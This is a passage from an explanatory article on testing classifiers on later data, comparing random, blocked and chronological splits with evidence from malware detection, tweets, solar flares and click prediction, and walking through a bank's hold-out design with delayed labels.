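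In each dataset, all the test data come from after a cut date. Cai and Ye kept the test data the same and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets. The benchmark's creators had trained on the older part and validated on the newest part, to imitate the step from past to future. When Cai and Ye divided the earlier data at random instead, all 11 methods they tried scored better on the later test data, by between 0.7 and 4.3 percent and by 2.17 percent on average. These percentages are relative increases in AUC for classification and relative decreases in error for the other tasks.

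Cai and Ye gave two reasons. One is *training lag*. A developer who saves the newest data for validation trains the model on older data, which are less like the test data. To measure this effect, they kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved the training data closer to the test period. Scores for three of the methods rose by 1.62 percent on average. ModernNCA gained the most, at 2.19 percent. It predicts by looking up similar training examples, so it benefits directly from recent ones.

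The other reason is *validation bias*. If the validation data come right after the training data but the test data come much later, the developer picks a model that copes well with a small change, when it will face a larger one. Making the two time gaps more alike improved scores by 0.59 percent.

These findings led Cai and Ye to propose their own date-based split, which runs backwards. The model trains on the newest data before the cut date, and the developer validates it on older data. This assumes that the amount of change depends on the length of the time gap and not on its direction. The assumption lowers performance, since scores fell by 0.91 percent when they moved the validation set to the other side of the training data, but removing the lag raised scores by more. Overall, their split improved on the benchmark's by 2.18 percent, almost exactly as much as the random split did.

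Their split also gave steadier scores than random splits did. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17 percent relative to the benchmark's split, compared with 154 percent for random splits. Two methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, account for most of the 154 percent, with increases of 456 and 616 percent, while three of the neural networks hardly changed. Cai and Ye also pooled results from three different random splits, so the figure includes variation between those splits.

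The gains vary widely between datasets. Switching to the random split raised the AUC of TabR, another method that looks up similar examples, from 0.573 to 0.621 on the offers data but lowered it from 0.844 to 0.815 on loan defaults. TabR's error on house prices dropped by 11 percent, and its other five scores changed by less than 1.5 percent. House prices also account for about three quarters of the measured effect of training lag. Of the eight datasets, offers and house prices have the records most unevenly spread over time, so other data may show much smaller gains. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) has since adopted Cai and Ye's training procedure, but on the same benchmark, so it doesn't show how widely the result holds.

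Cai and Ye's result supports using a random validation set to choose a model. They did not propose using the score on that set to forecast later performance. They judged every split by the model's score on later data, so their evidence for random splits depends on a later-period hold-out. A developer can follow their advice and still test on later data by setting aside everything after a cut date, splitting the earlier data at random to train and choose a model, and scoring the chosen model once on the later data. Another way to reduce the lag is to choose the settings on a dated split and then retrain on all the data up to the cut date, but this leaves no validation set for deciding when to stop retraining.

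### How far the estimates miss later scores

A developer can use a random hold-out to certify a classifier only if the hold-out score is close to the classifier's score on later data. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, checked this on about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages, which native speakers had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. For each language they trained a classifier on the first 10,000 tweets and scored it on the next 10,000, then trained on the first 20,000 and scored it on the 10,000 after those, and so on. This gave 138 training sets across the 13 languages.

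They then estimated each later score from the training set alone, in six ways. Three were forms of ten-fold cross-validation, one with random folds and two with *blocked* folds, each a run of consecutive tweets. The other three were sequential. They took stretches of the training set, trained on the earlier part of each stretch and tested on the rest. (The paper calls everything before the later tweets "in-sample" data, but none of the six estimates is a training accuracy.)

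The table shows the median error of each estimate, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high. Alpha measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The F1 score here is the average for negative and positive tweets.

| Estimate | Error in Alpha | Error in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation, stratified | +0.046 | +0.030 |
| Blocked cross-validation, stratified | +0.009 | +0.008 |
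| Blocked cross-validation, not stratified | +0.013 | +0.016 |
| Sequential, 9:1 split, 20 stretches | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Sequential, 9:1 split, 10 stretches | −0.023 | −0.009 |
| Sequential, 2:1 split, 10 stretches | −0.031 | −0.013 |

Random cross-validation overestimated performance and had the largest errors in Alpha. The sequential methods underestimated performance, probably because each estimate came from a classifier trained on less data than the real one. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that nobody should use random cross-validation for data of this kind. They found no significant difference between the best blocked method and the best sequential method.

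Still, a median error of 0.03 in F1 is not large, and the medians hide much bigger differences between languages. For Albanian, where the labels were poor, random cross-validation overestimated Alpha by 0.206. For Portuguese, where the topics changed radically, all six estimates were too low, and random cross-validation came closest. The study also tested each classifier only on the tweets that came immediately afterwards, so it does not show how far off the estimates would have been a year later.

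Other comparisons also give mixed results. In a test published with *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset for predicting flight delays, AUC was on average 0.057 higher for random splits than for splits by date. For one of the neural networks, AUC differed by 0.045 between the two splits, but accuracy was almost the same, at 68.8 percent with the random split and 68.9 percent with the dated one.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random and dated splits for three models that predict clicks on advertisements. At one cut date, AUC was about 0.014 higher with the random split than on the nearest later day, though the size of the training sets may explain part of this. At another cut date, the difference was 0.001 or less for all three models. Subtracting a gap measured once from every later random-split score could easily give wrong estimates.

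### Near-copies in the training and test sets

The main objection to random splits is that cases close together in time are often nearly identical. The proof that a hold-out is unbiased needs each held-out case to be an independent draw. If the training set contains a near-copy of almost every test case, a classifier can score well by remembering the copies. It will have no such help with next year's cases. (The same thing happens when one patient or customer has records on both sides of a split.)

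In *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, for example, Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues (2021) used magnetic measurements of active regions on the Sun to predict whether a strong flare would follow within 24 hours. Each example covered 12 hours of measurements, and the next example from the same region started one hour later, so the two shared 11 hours. The classifier in this experiment used only the last reading of each measurement, but neighbouring examples were still readings of the same region an hour apart. Their labels came from 24-hour windows that overlapped by 23 hours, so they usually had the same label.

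The data fall into five partitions covering separate periods. The skill score is the share of strong flares that the classifier catches minus the share of other cases in which it raises a false alarm, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Random ten-fold cross-validation within one partition gave an average score of 0.92, while training on one partition and testing on another gave an average of 0.60. *Challenges with Extreme Class-Imbalance and Temporal Coherence* (Ahmadzadeh, Kempton and colleagues, 2019) reported scores of about 0.88 and 0.71 from an earlier version of the experiment.

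The near-copies probably explain much of the drop from 0.92 to 0.60, but these experiments can't show how much. The Sun's magnetic activity rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, so a classifier that learned from one partition would have had trouble with another even without near-copies. The researchers also tested every pair of partitions in both directions, so half of the classifiers learned from later data and predicted earlier flares, and the drop therefore doesn't measure only accuracy on later data.

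Near-copies also hide the usual sign of overfitting, which is a much lower score on the hold-out than on the training data. If the hold-out is full of near-copies, a classifier that has memorised its training data will score high on both, as Ahmadzadeh and colleagues warned in 2019.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) found this pattern in data from a ship that recorded its operation once per second. With random splits, training and test scores were close for all six models. When the researchers trained on the first 80 percent of the records and tested on the rest, the two scores differed widely for the models that combine many decision trees. The ranking of the two families of models also reversed, so a developer relying on the random split would have chosen the wrong family for the later records. These models predicted an amount of fuel rather than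 a class, but a classifier can memorize near-copies in the same way.

The gap between training and later accuracy is the sum of optimism and time loss. Near-copies of training examples in the hold-out make the optimism look too small and the time loss too large. The earlier classifier scored 99 percent in training, 94 percent on a same-period hold-out and 87 percent on later data, which implies 5 points of optimism and 7 of time loss. If near-copies had inflated the hold-out score and the true figure was 89 percent, the optimism would be 10 points and the time loss 2. The developer would have attributed 5 points of memorisation to the passage of time.

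### Blocked cross-validation

Defenders of cross-validation can reply that shuffling causes the problem. In blocked cross-validation, the developer keeps the cases in order and cuts them into consecutive blocks, each of which serves once as the test set. With 1,000 daily records and ten random folds, about 99 percent of test days have an adjacent day in the training set. With ten blocks of 100 days, at most 2 percent do. The developer can eliminate this remaining overlap by excluding a few days on either side of the test block from the training set.

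This keeps most of the benefits of cross-validation, since every period appears in the test and each classifier trains on nearly all the data. Mozetič and colleagues reduced the median error in Alpha from 0.046 to 0.009 by using stratified blocks. In Schnaubelt's simulations, it cut the typical error from 16.1 to 10.6 points when the average of the series jumped, which was about as good as testing on later data.

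But blocking helped little on a series whose pattern steadily weakened. It reduced the error only from 4.4 to 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for the growing window. When change continues in one direction, next year's cases differ from all the training data. Most test blocks, however, fall between earlier and later training data, so a classifier can do well on them by averaging the two.

Schnaubelt found a similar pattern in real share prices. He trained models to predict whether a stock in the S&P 500 index would do better than the median stock that day. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, random cross-validation overstated later accuracy by 0.89 percentage points on average and blocked cross-validation by 0.41. The best of the methods that always test on later data overstated it by 0.17. These errors are substantial for a task where accuracy is typically about 54 percent,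 only 4 points better than guessing.

Blocking also requires choosing how long a gap to leave. A few hours may be enough to separate two readings from a ship, but Mozetič and colleagues note that tweets can depend on each other over long periods through recurring events, influential users and personal habits. A gap long enough to remove all such links could use up much of the training data. Even with a perfect gap, a classifier tested on any block except the last has trained on cases from after the test period, which nobody could have had at the time. For example, a malware detector tested this way on apps from 2015 may already have learned from malware from 2018.

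## The case for testing only on later data

People use a classifier on cases that did not exist when its developer trained it. Advocates of later-period testing argue that a test should reproduce this situation, because mixing periods lets the classifier learn things nobody could have known at the time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, holds that any study making a claim about future performance needs to split its data chronologically. It also points out that data from a single moment can't show change over time, however a researcher divides them.

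Near-copies make the problem worse, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Malware comes in families of related programs. Suppose a collection contains 100 apps from a family that first appeared in 2016. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the classifier trains on about 90 of these apps and is tested on the other 10 or so, so it has already learned what the family has in common. A classifier trained at the end of 2014 would have had none of the 100 to learn from. Removing near-copies would not remove this advantage, because two apps from one family can differ in most details and still share the traits that identify the family.

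### Three constraints on a fair test

Kan and colleagues turned this argument into three constraints and measured the effect of breaking them. They took 259,230 apps dated 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo, a public archive of Android apps. About 10 percent were malware overall, and 8 to 12 percent in each month. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three programs. Those apps are the hardest to classify, so excluding them probably raised every score in the study.

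They tested Drebin alongside DeepDrebin, which feeds Drebin's yes-or-no facts about each app into a neural network. To save computing time, they kept only the 10,000 facts with the largest weights. They chose these facts using only apps from 2014, so even this step used no data from the test years. In the main experiment, they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next 48 months without retraining.

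Their first constraint is that every training app must be older than every test app:

time(i) < time(j) for every training app i and every test app j

Cross-validation breaks this constraint by putting members of later families into the training set. Testing on older apps as well as newer ones also breaks it. This tends to raise the score, because a detector that has learned one variant of an old family will often recognise the others.

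The second constraint is that the harmless and malicious apps in each test month must come from the same period, and the same should hold for the training data. Researchers often collect the two classes from different places, and one collection may be years older than the other. If all the harmless apps are newer, a classifier can learn that apps calling recently added Android functions are harmless. It then distinguishes old apps from new ones, which doesn't help it detect new malware.

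The table shows F1 scores with malware at 10 percent of both the training and the test apps.

| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps from before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three constraints met | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Breaking the second constraint lowered Drebin's score here and hardly changed DeepDrebin's. In the 2019 version of Kan and colleagues' study, which used about half as many apps, it raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. A shortcut based on dates helps if date and class are related the same way in the test apps as in the training apps, and hurts if they aren't. This may explain why the two results differ, and it means a tester can't correct for mismatched periods by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

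The third constraint is that the share of malware in the test must be close to its share in actual use. As in the earlier confusion table, a higher share raises F1 without any improvement in the detector. When Kan and colleagues raised the share to 90 percent in both training and test data but kept the dates in order, F1 was 0.80 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. Both scores are lower than the 0.95 that a rule flagging every app would get, since with 90 percent malware its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1. With 10 percent malware, the same rule scores 0.18. Cross-validation at 90 percent malware gave 0.98 for both detectors, so a paper could report 0.98 for a method that scores below 0.5 when the test meets all three constraints.

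This constraint applies only to the test. A developer can choose the share of malware in the training data to suit the purpose. With 55 percent malware in training, Drebin caught more malicious apps but raised more false alarms.

Meeting all three constraints doesn't guarantee a realistic score. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of Android apps that meet them. When they trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its average score was 0.88 on one collection and 0.72 on the other. In the first collection, most of the malware came from an archive that supplied hardly any of the harmless apps. To test how much such a difference can matter, they trained Drebin on harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. Its F1 was 0.90 when the test apps followed the same split and 0.08 when they swapped the sources.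 The classifier had mostly learned to recognise the stores, much as a classifier trained on malware and harmless apps from different periods learns to recognise the period.

### Area under time

One F1 score for 48 months doesn't show whether a detector failed gradually or all at once. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate a separate score for each month and summarise the curve by its *area under time*, or AUT. If f₁ is the score in the first month, f₂ the score in the second, and so on for N months, then:

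AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (N − 1)

Each term in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring months, which is the area under the line that joins them. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean of these gives an AUT of 0.6. A detector that scored 0.6 every month would have the same AUT but would be a much better choice for the fifth month. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over a stated period, but a tester who reports it should also show the monthly scores.

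AUT gives every month nearly the same weight, however few apps it contains. Chow and colleagues found only 75 apps for December 2016 in a collection with the same size and dates as TESSERACT's. Leaving out that month raised a newer detector's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. A score that pools all the apps gives less weight to small months, so it can differ from the AUT. Drebin's pooled F1 was 0.47 and its AUT was 0.50. DeepDrebin's were 0.36 and 0.49, a difference that seems too large for the weighting alone to explain.

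### Four years without retraining

In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. Over the 48 later months, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. The AUT for each year shows when their performance declined.

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Most of the early loss was in recall. Precision stayed stable for the first two years, and the detectors still classified harmless apps about as well as before, but they missed more and more malware, as one would expect if new malware families were the main cause. Drebin's AUT had already fallen to 0.75 in the first three months of 2015, perhaps partly because it had trained on one year of apps instead of five.

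The longer test also changed the conclusion about deep learning. The 2019 version of Kan and colleagues' study tested three detectors over 24 months. Drebin did better than the neural network in the first few months, but the neural network had the higher AUT, 0.64 compared with 0.58, and Kan and colleagues concluded that it was the most robust to the passage of time. The third detector, MaMaDroid, which looks at how an app's functions call one another, had an AUT of 0.32. It had been the best of the three on published figures, because its developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 from a test in which 86 percent of the apps were malware.

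On the larger collection, the neural network was again ahead after 24 months, by 0.64 to 0.61, but after 48 months it was behind by 0.01. Its lead came entirely from the second year, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the general claim that it was more robust. Their first test had met all three constraints but was too short to support that claim.

### Other kinds of data

The same pattern appears in a very different task. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, tested classifiers that infer what kind of service, such as media streaming, produced a stretch of encrypted network traffic. They split about eleven months of data once at random, holding out 30 percent for testing, and once by date, training on everything before 6 May 2021 and testing on the rest. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five kinds of service.

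| Classifier | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, later | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 94.2% | 77.0% | 93.9% | 74.6% |
| YaTC | 90.6% | 78.6% | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| NetMamba | 91.6% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| SEROA | 94.6% | 83.9% | 94.4% | 82.2% |

The first three are existing classifiers with macro-F1 scores of about 90 percent or more on the random split and about 75 percent on later traffic. SEROA, the paper's own method, uses the same network design as ET-BERT but prepares it differently before training on the labels. This preparation encourages the network to rely on more stable parts of the traffic, such as packet length, rather than on parts that are random, such as connection identifiers, or that depend on the route the data took.

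SEROA beat ET-BERT by only half a point on the random split, but by more than 7 points on later traffic. A developer who had only the random-split results would have seen little reason to prefer SEROA. This is perhaps the best practical argument for testing on later data, since the results can change which classifier a developer chooses as well as how much accuracy they expect it to lose.

The selection of data may have made the later test too easy. Liu and colleagues kept 89 of the original 120 applications and required each to appear often enough both before and after the cut date. Traffic on a real network would also include newly released applications. When they froze most of each existing model and trained only its final part, macro-F1 scores on later traffic were only 21 to 50 percent. But these models scored only 24 to 55 percent on the random split, so the passage of time explains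 little of their low scores.

Results on newer Android apps are similar to those on apps from 2014 to 2018. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps dated 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.5 percent on apps from 2017 to 61.5 percent on apps from 2021. The paper's own system, which runs each app and uses no labelled examples, stayed between about 87 and 92 percent. That comparison may break the first constraint, because the system probably uses a recent general-purpose AI model, which could have learned from reports about the malware in the test.

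Some classifiers lose much less. Kan and colleagues trained a detector of malicious PDF files on four weeks of data from 2012, and its AUT for the next ten weeks was 0.97. They suggest that PDF malware may be easier to recognise, or that ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) studied four language tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date, including recognising names in tweets and telling positive from negative product reviews. Classifiers built on pretrained language models got worse over time on some tasks but not all, while networks that started from random word representations got much worse. Training on more recent data improved the score in every task, even where the older classifier's score had not fallen. A steady score on later data therefore doesn't prove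 that a classifier is still as good as a newly trained one would be.

### Outdated classifiers and harder cases

The most serious objection to a later-period test is that it can't show whether a low score comes from an outdated classifier or from later cases that are harder for any classifier. Kan and colleagues saw the F1 score of a Windows malware detector drop at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in that year's data. Agarwal and Nenkova note that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017 and that tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names. A change in the score between 2017 and 2018 may therefore have little to do with the classifier's age.

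Drebin's results also show that the detector's age can't be the only influence on its performance. Its AUT was 0.31 in the first three months of 2017, rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the fourth. The detector was only getting older, so the rise must have come from the apps.

In click prediction, differences between individual days can be larger than the effect of age. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, the random split's advantage in AUC over the nearest later day was about 0.014 for one cut date and almost nil for another, only a day later. The data are 40 million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. The study tested models from both cut dates on the whole of 28 October and the whole of 29 October, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the day with the effect of newer training data. These are the AUCs for logistic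 regression:

| Test day | Trained on 21–25 October | Trained on 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| 29 October | 0.735 | 0.737 |

Testing on 29 October instead of 28 October lowered the AUC by about 0.015, whichever training data the model had used. Moving the training period forward by a day raised it by only 0.002, and part of that gain may come from a larger training set. The other two models in the study follow the same pattern. The random split gave an AUC of 0.746. The older model did slightly better than that on 28 October and worse on 29 October, so testing on either day alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about ageing. For the second cut date, the gap was almost nil on the nearest day but between 0.009 and 0.019 two and three days later.

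To control for this problem, researchers can test a second classifier, trained on newer data, on the same later cases. Both classifiers will do badly if the later cases are harder, but the newer one will do better if the old one is out of date. The two training sets should be the same size, since otherwise the newer classifier may do better just because it had more examples. The most direct version of this test uses a fresh reference classifier, which is trained on data from the same later period as the test cases.

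*Mind the Gap* (2021) applied this control to language models. It compared older and more up-to-date models, trained on equal amounts of data, on the same test set, and did this for five test periods. The older models did worse in a similar way each time, so the result didn't depend on one unusual period. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) also kept the test period fixed while varying the date of the training data. It fitted a line to the scores and reported the slope as the average drop in score per period. Averaging over many training dates with the same time lag, as Holzinger and Colletti did for the yearbook portraits, also helps even out differences in difficulty between periods.

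Two studies together provide a rough version of the control for Drebin. Kan and colleagues tested a detector from 2014 on apps from each later year, and Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on each year's apps and tested it on the next year's. The table shows the AUTs.

| Test year | Trained on 2014 | Trained on the previous year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
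| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Both detectors for 2015 learned from 2014 apps and scored almost the same, which suggests that the two studies are comparable. Harder apps can't explain the old detector's decline over the whole period, because the newer detector scored higher in 2018 than in 2015.

The old detector's later-period scores alone would have misled a tester in both 2017 and 2018. Between 2016 and 2017 its AUT fell by 0.12, but so did the newer detector's. The 2017 apps seem to have been harder for both, and there is no sign that the old detector fell further behind. Between 2017 and 2018 the old detector's AUT stayed at 0.39, while the newer one's rose by 0.17. The old detector was therefore falling behind quickly, and its score held steady only because the 2018 apps were easier.

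The comparison is rough because the yearly training sets differ somewhat in size, and the newer detector was trained on the previous year's apps. A fresh reference classifier would probably have scored even higher.

### How far ahead the test should reach

A 48-month test measures how well a detector works if nobody updates it for four years. Many developers retrain more often. When Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the labelled apps up to that point, the AUTs over the same 48 months were 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. Cross-validation had given 0.85 and 0.84, so it overestimated the accuracy of the retrained detectors by only about 0.06 and 0.02, compared with 0.35 for a detector left alone for four years.

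The case against random splits is therefore much stronger for classifiers that stay in use for a long time without new labels. Such use is common because labels are expensive. Monthly retraining needed labels for about 200,000 apps over the four years. Kan and colleagues also tried labelling only the 1 percent of each month's apps that the detector was least certain about, roughly 2,000 in all, which raised the AUTs to 0.63 and 0.65. A developer who plans to update a classifier this way should follow the same schedule in the test.

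Testing only on later data can also underestimate a detector's performance. Kan and colleagues dated each app by the last time someone changed its code, so a malicious app from 2014 that reappeared unchanged in an app store in 2017 would count as a 2014 app and be excluded from the test. Companies in the industry told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. A detector in use would encounter this malware alongside new families, and would probably catch a larger share of the old malware than of the new, so its recall could be higher in practice than in the later-period test. Kan and colleagues accept that an antivirus company may want to test on both older and newer threats, but leave open how to do so.

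## How a later-period hold-out is designed

To build a later-period hold-out, a developer picks a past date, trains a classifier on what people knew then, and tests it on later cases. Most design mistakes let in information that nobody had on that date.

Suppose a bank wants to predict, when a complaint arrives, whether it will pay the customer compensation within six months. The inputs are the complaint's text and the number of complaints the customer made in the previous 90 days. The bank has records from January 2020 to December 2026. It is now 1 January 2027, and the bank plans to train a new classifier once a year.

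### Choosing the dates

Each complaint has several dates. A customer might dispute a charge from March, complain in May and receive compensation in September. The bank should sort the complaints by arrival date, because that is when the classifier has to make its prediction. If it sorted them by the date of the charge, a 2025 complaint about a 2023 charge would count as a 2023 case, and the classifier could learn from it about 2025 complaints. The date a record entered the database can also be misleading, for example if staff typed up old letters years later. The bank also needs the compensation date, which shows when it learned the label.

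The inputs also have to be as they were when the complaint arrived. If a manager adds a note to the file after deciding to pay, a classifier that reads the note will seem very accurate in the test but do much worse on new complaints, which don't have the note yet.

Sometimes the date needed to order the records is missing or unreliable. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, tested classifiers that assign product codes to government purchases. He could not order the purchases by the purchase dates in California's records, so he used the fiscal year. The records covered only three fiscal years, so holding out the last one set aside a third of the data instead of the intended fifth.

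Next, the bank chooses the cut date and the length of the test. It retrains once a year, so the test should cover a full year. The newest complaints with six full months behind them are from June 2026, so the latest possible test year runs from July 2025 to June 2026, and the cut date is 1 July 2025. On that date, the newest complaints with final labels were from December 2024. The test therefore follows the same timetable as the real classifier, 18 months earlier:

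| | Test | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Training complaints | January 2020 – December 2024 | January 2020 – June 2026 |
| Gap | January – June 2025 | July – December 2026 |
| Complaints to classify | July 2025 – June 2026 | January – December 2027 |

The rules behind these dates are:

training complaints: arrival date + 6 months ≤ cut date

test complaints: cut date ≤ arrival date < cut date + 12 months

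A test that covers less time than the model will be in use could miss most of the change in the data. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, trained a classifier to identify which of two records from the same hard drive came first. Its AUC was 0.525 for records a month apart, hardly better than guessing, but 0.734 for records three to six months apart. The paper recommends testing on data from as long after the training period as the model will be in use.

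### Labels that arrive late

The table has a gap because the bank needs six months to find out whether a complaint leads to compensation. If the bank eventually compensates 40 percent of complainants and makes a quarter of the payouts within two months, only 10 percent of the complaints from early May will have led to a payout by 1 July 2025. Labeling the rest "no compensation" would make 30 percent of the labels for these complaints wrong. A classifier trained on them could learn that complaints about a product launched that spring rarely lead to compensation.

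A developer working in 2027 can also easily make the opposite mistake of training on the final labels for May 2025, which are in the database by then. Nobody had those labels on 1 July 2025, so the score would measure a classifier that the bank could not have built at that time.

Putting the cases in date order doesn't prevent either mistake. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a strictly chronological test on loans, with a cut date of 31 December 2009 and nine yearly test periods. One version retrains on the previous three years, so the model for 2015 is trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. But in January 2015, a lender could not have known how most loans from late 2014 would turn out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) deals with this problem when predicting the use of homelessness services over 12 months.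 For a model dated 1 January 2019, the newest training labels covered the year 2018. The training data also included earlier 12-month periods, going back three months at a time to 2013.

Unfinished labels can cause very large errors. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict mortgage defaults, counting every loan that had not yet defaulted as a good one. For the six most recent years of loans, the predicted default rates were too low, with a median error of 59 to 66 percent. Unfinished labels also look like a change over time. ADWIN, a common tool for detecting drift, compares older and newer data and drops the older data when the two differ. Yin and colleagues proved that, given enough data with unfinished labels, ADWIN keeps only the newest group even if nothing has changed, because that group has had the least time for outcomes to arrive.

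A gap avoids the problem but excludes the newest cases, where a real change would appear first. Yin and colleagues prefer to keep these cases and correct for their *maturity*, the share of outcomes that have already arrived. In the bank's example, dividing the 10 percent payout rate for early May by a maturity of 0.25 gives the correct 40 percent. Such corrections reduced the error in classifiers' predicted rates by 73 percent in one dataset and 91 percent in another. They rely on outcomes arriving at the usual speed. In an example with a seven-year horizon, the standard correction overstated the final rate by 19 percent when outcomes arrived 30 percent faster than usual.

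The gap is the simpler choice for the bank, and it doesn't make the test unfairly hard, because the bank will also be missing final labels for the previous six months when it trains the real classifier in January 2027.

Late labels can also distort the test set. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank confirms only after a dispute, and diagnoses that depend on laboratory results. If the delay is unrelated to the label and the model, a score based on the labels that have arrived is only out of date. Otherwise it can be biased. In the bank's data, a payout makes the label final at once, but "no compensation" becomes final only after six months, so after two months the only complaints with final labels are those that led to compensation. The bank should therefore wait six months before including any complaint,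 even one it settled in a week.

Another reason for a gap is that when inputs look back in time, the last training cases and the first test cases can share most of their inputs, much like the overlapping solar readings in Ahmadzadeh and colleagues' flare data. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark built on long hourly series, leaves 168 hours between the training and test periods because its tasks use inputs from up to 168 hours back and predict up to 168 hours ahead. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts from computer networks, removed everything within 30 minutes of the cut. Looking back is not leakage in itself, since in July 2025 the bank knew how often a customer had complained that spring. The bank's six-month gap is longer than its 90-day look-back, so it prevents this overlap as well.

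### Keeping the test year closed

Before training a classifier, a developer usually prepares the data, for example by choosing which words to count, rescaling numbers and filling in missing values. These steps must use only data from before the cut. If the bank picks the 10,000 words most closely related to compensation from all the data for 2020 to 2026, it will include words that became important only in the test year. Thresholds must also be set using only data from before the cut. The study of network alerts set its threshold for an extreme event at the 95th percentile of the training period and kept it fixed for the test.

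The bank also has to choose the classifier's settings without using the test year, which it can do by running a smaller version of the same test on the earlier data. It trains on complaints up to June 2023, leaves a gap of six months and compares the settings on complaints from 2024, whose labels were all final by the end of June 2025. It then retrains with the best settings on everything up to December 2024, so that the classifier also learns from the newest complaints available for training.

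Cai and Ye's results suggest choosing the settings on a random part of the earlier data instead. The tutorial *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought* objects that this ignores how well each model performs on later data. Falessi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data*, compared the two approaches on 15 software projects, where the task was to predict which parts of a program's latest release contained defects. They used each method on the earlier releases to choose one of nine kinds of classifier. Always testing on the next release led to better choices than ten-fold cross-validation or random resampling. All three methods tended to overestimate the chosen classifiers' performance, but testing on the next release overestimated it least.

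These results may differ partly because retraining on everything before the cut removes the training lag that explained much of Cai and Ye's gain. The rest of the difference probably depends on the data. In most of Falessi and colleagues' projects, the share of defective parts changed between the first and second half of the project.

The bank should score only one classifier on the test year, because the best of several scores is partly luck. If it scored 20 versions on 2,000 test complaints, and each version had a true accuracy of 84 percent and made errors unrelated to the others', the best would score about 85.5 percent. Versions of the same classifier tend to make similar errors, so luck would usually add less than that.

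Hindsight is harder to keep out, because a developer who remembers a scandal over overdraft fees in late 2025 may add an input for overdraft complaints that nobody would have thought of in June. To rule this out, the bank would have to freeze the classifier now and score it on complaints that arrive later. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* followed its 18 tests on past data with such a trial, a "shadow mode" deployment in which the model made predictions alongside the existing service.

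After the test, the bank should retrain on all the complaints with final labels, as the tutorial recommends. The classifier it uses in 2027 will therefore differ from the one it tested. The test score measures the bank's method of building classifiers, and it applies to the new classifier only if the extra 18 months of data don't change much.

### One cut or several

A single cut gives one score for one year. The bank can repeat the test with earlier cut dates to see how yearly retraining would have worked. In an *expanding window* (the growing window in Schnaubelt's simulations), each new classifier trains on all the data up to its cut date. In a *rolling window*, it trains on a fixed length of recent data, here three years.

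| Design | Training complaints | Test complaints | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut | Jan 2020 – Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | Accuracy of one classifier in one later year |
| Expanding window | Jan 2020 – Dec 2022 | Jul 2023 – Jun 2024 | Average accuracy with yearly retraining on all past data |
| | Jan 2020 – Dec 2023 | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | |
| | Jan 2020 – Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | |
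| Rolling window | Jan 2020 – Dec 2022 | Jul 2023 – Jun 2024 | Average accuracy with yearly retraining on the last three years |
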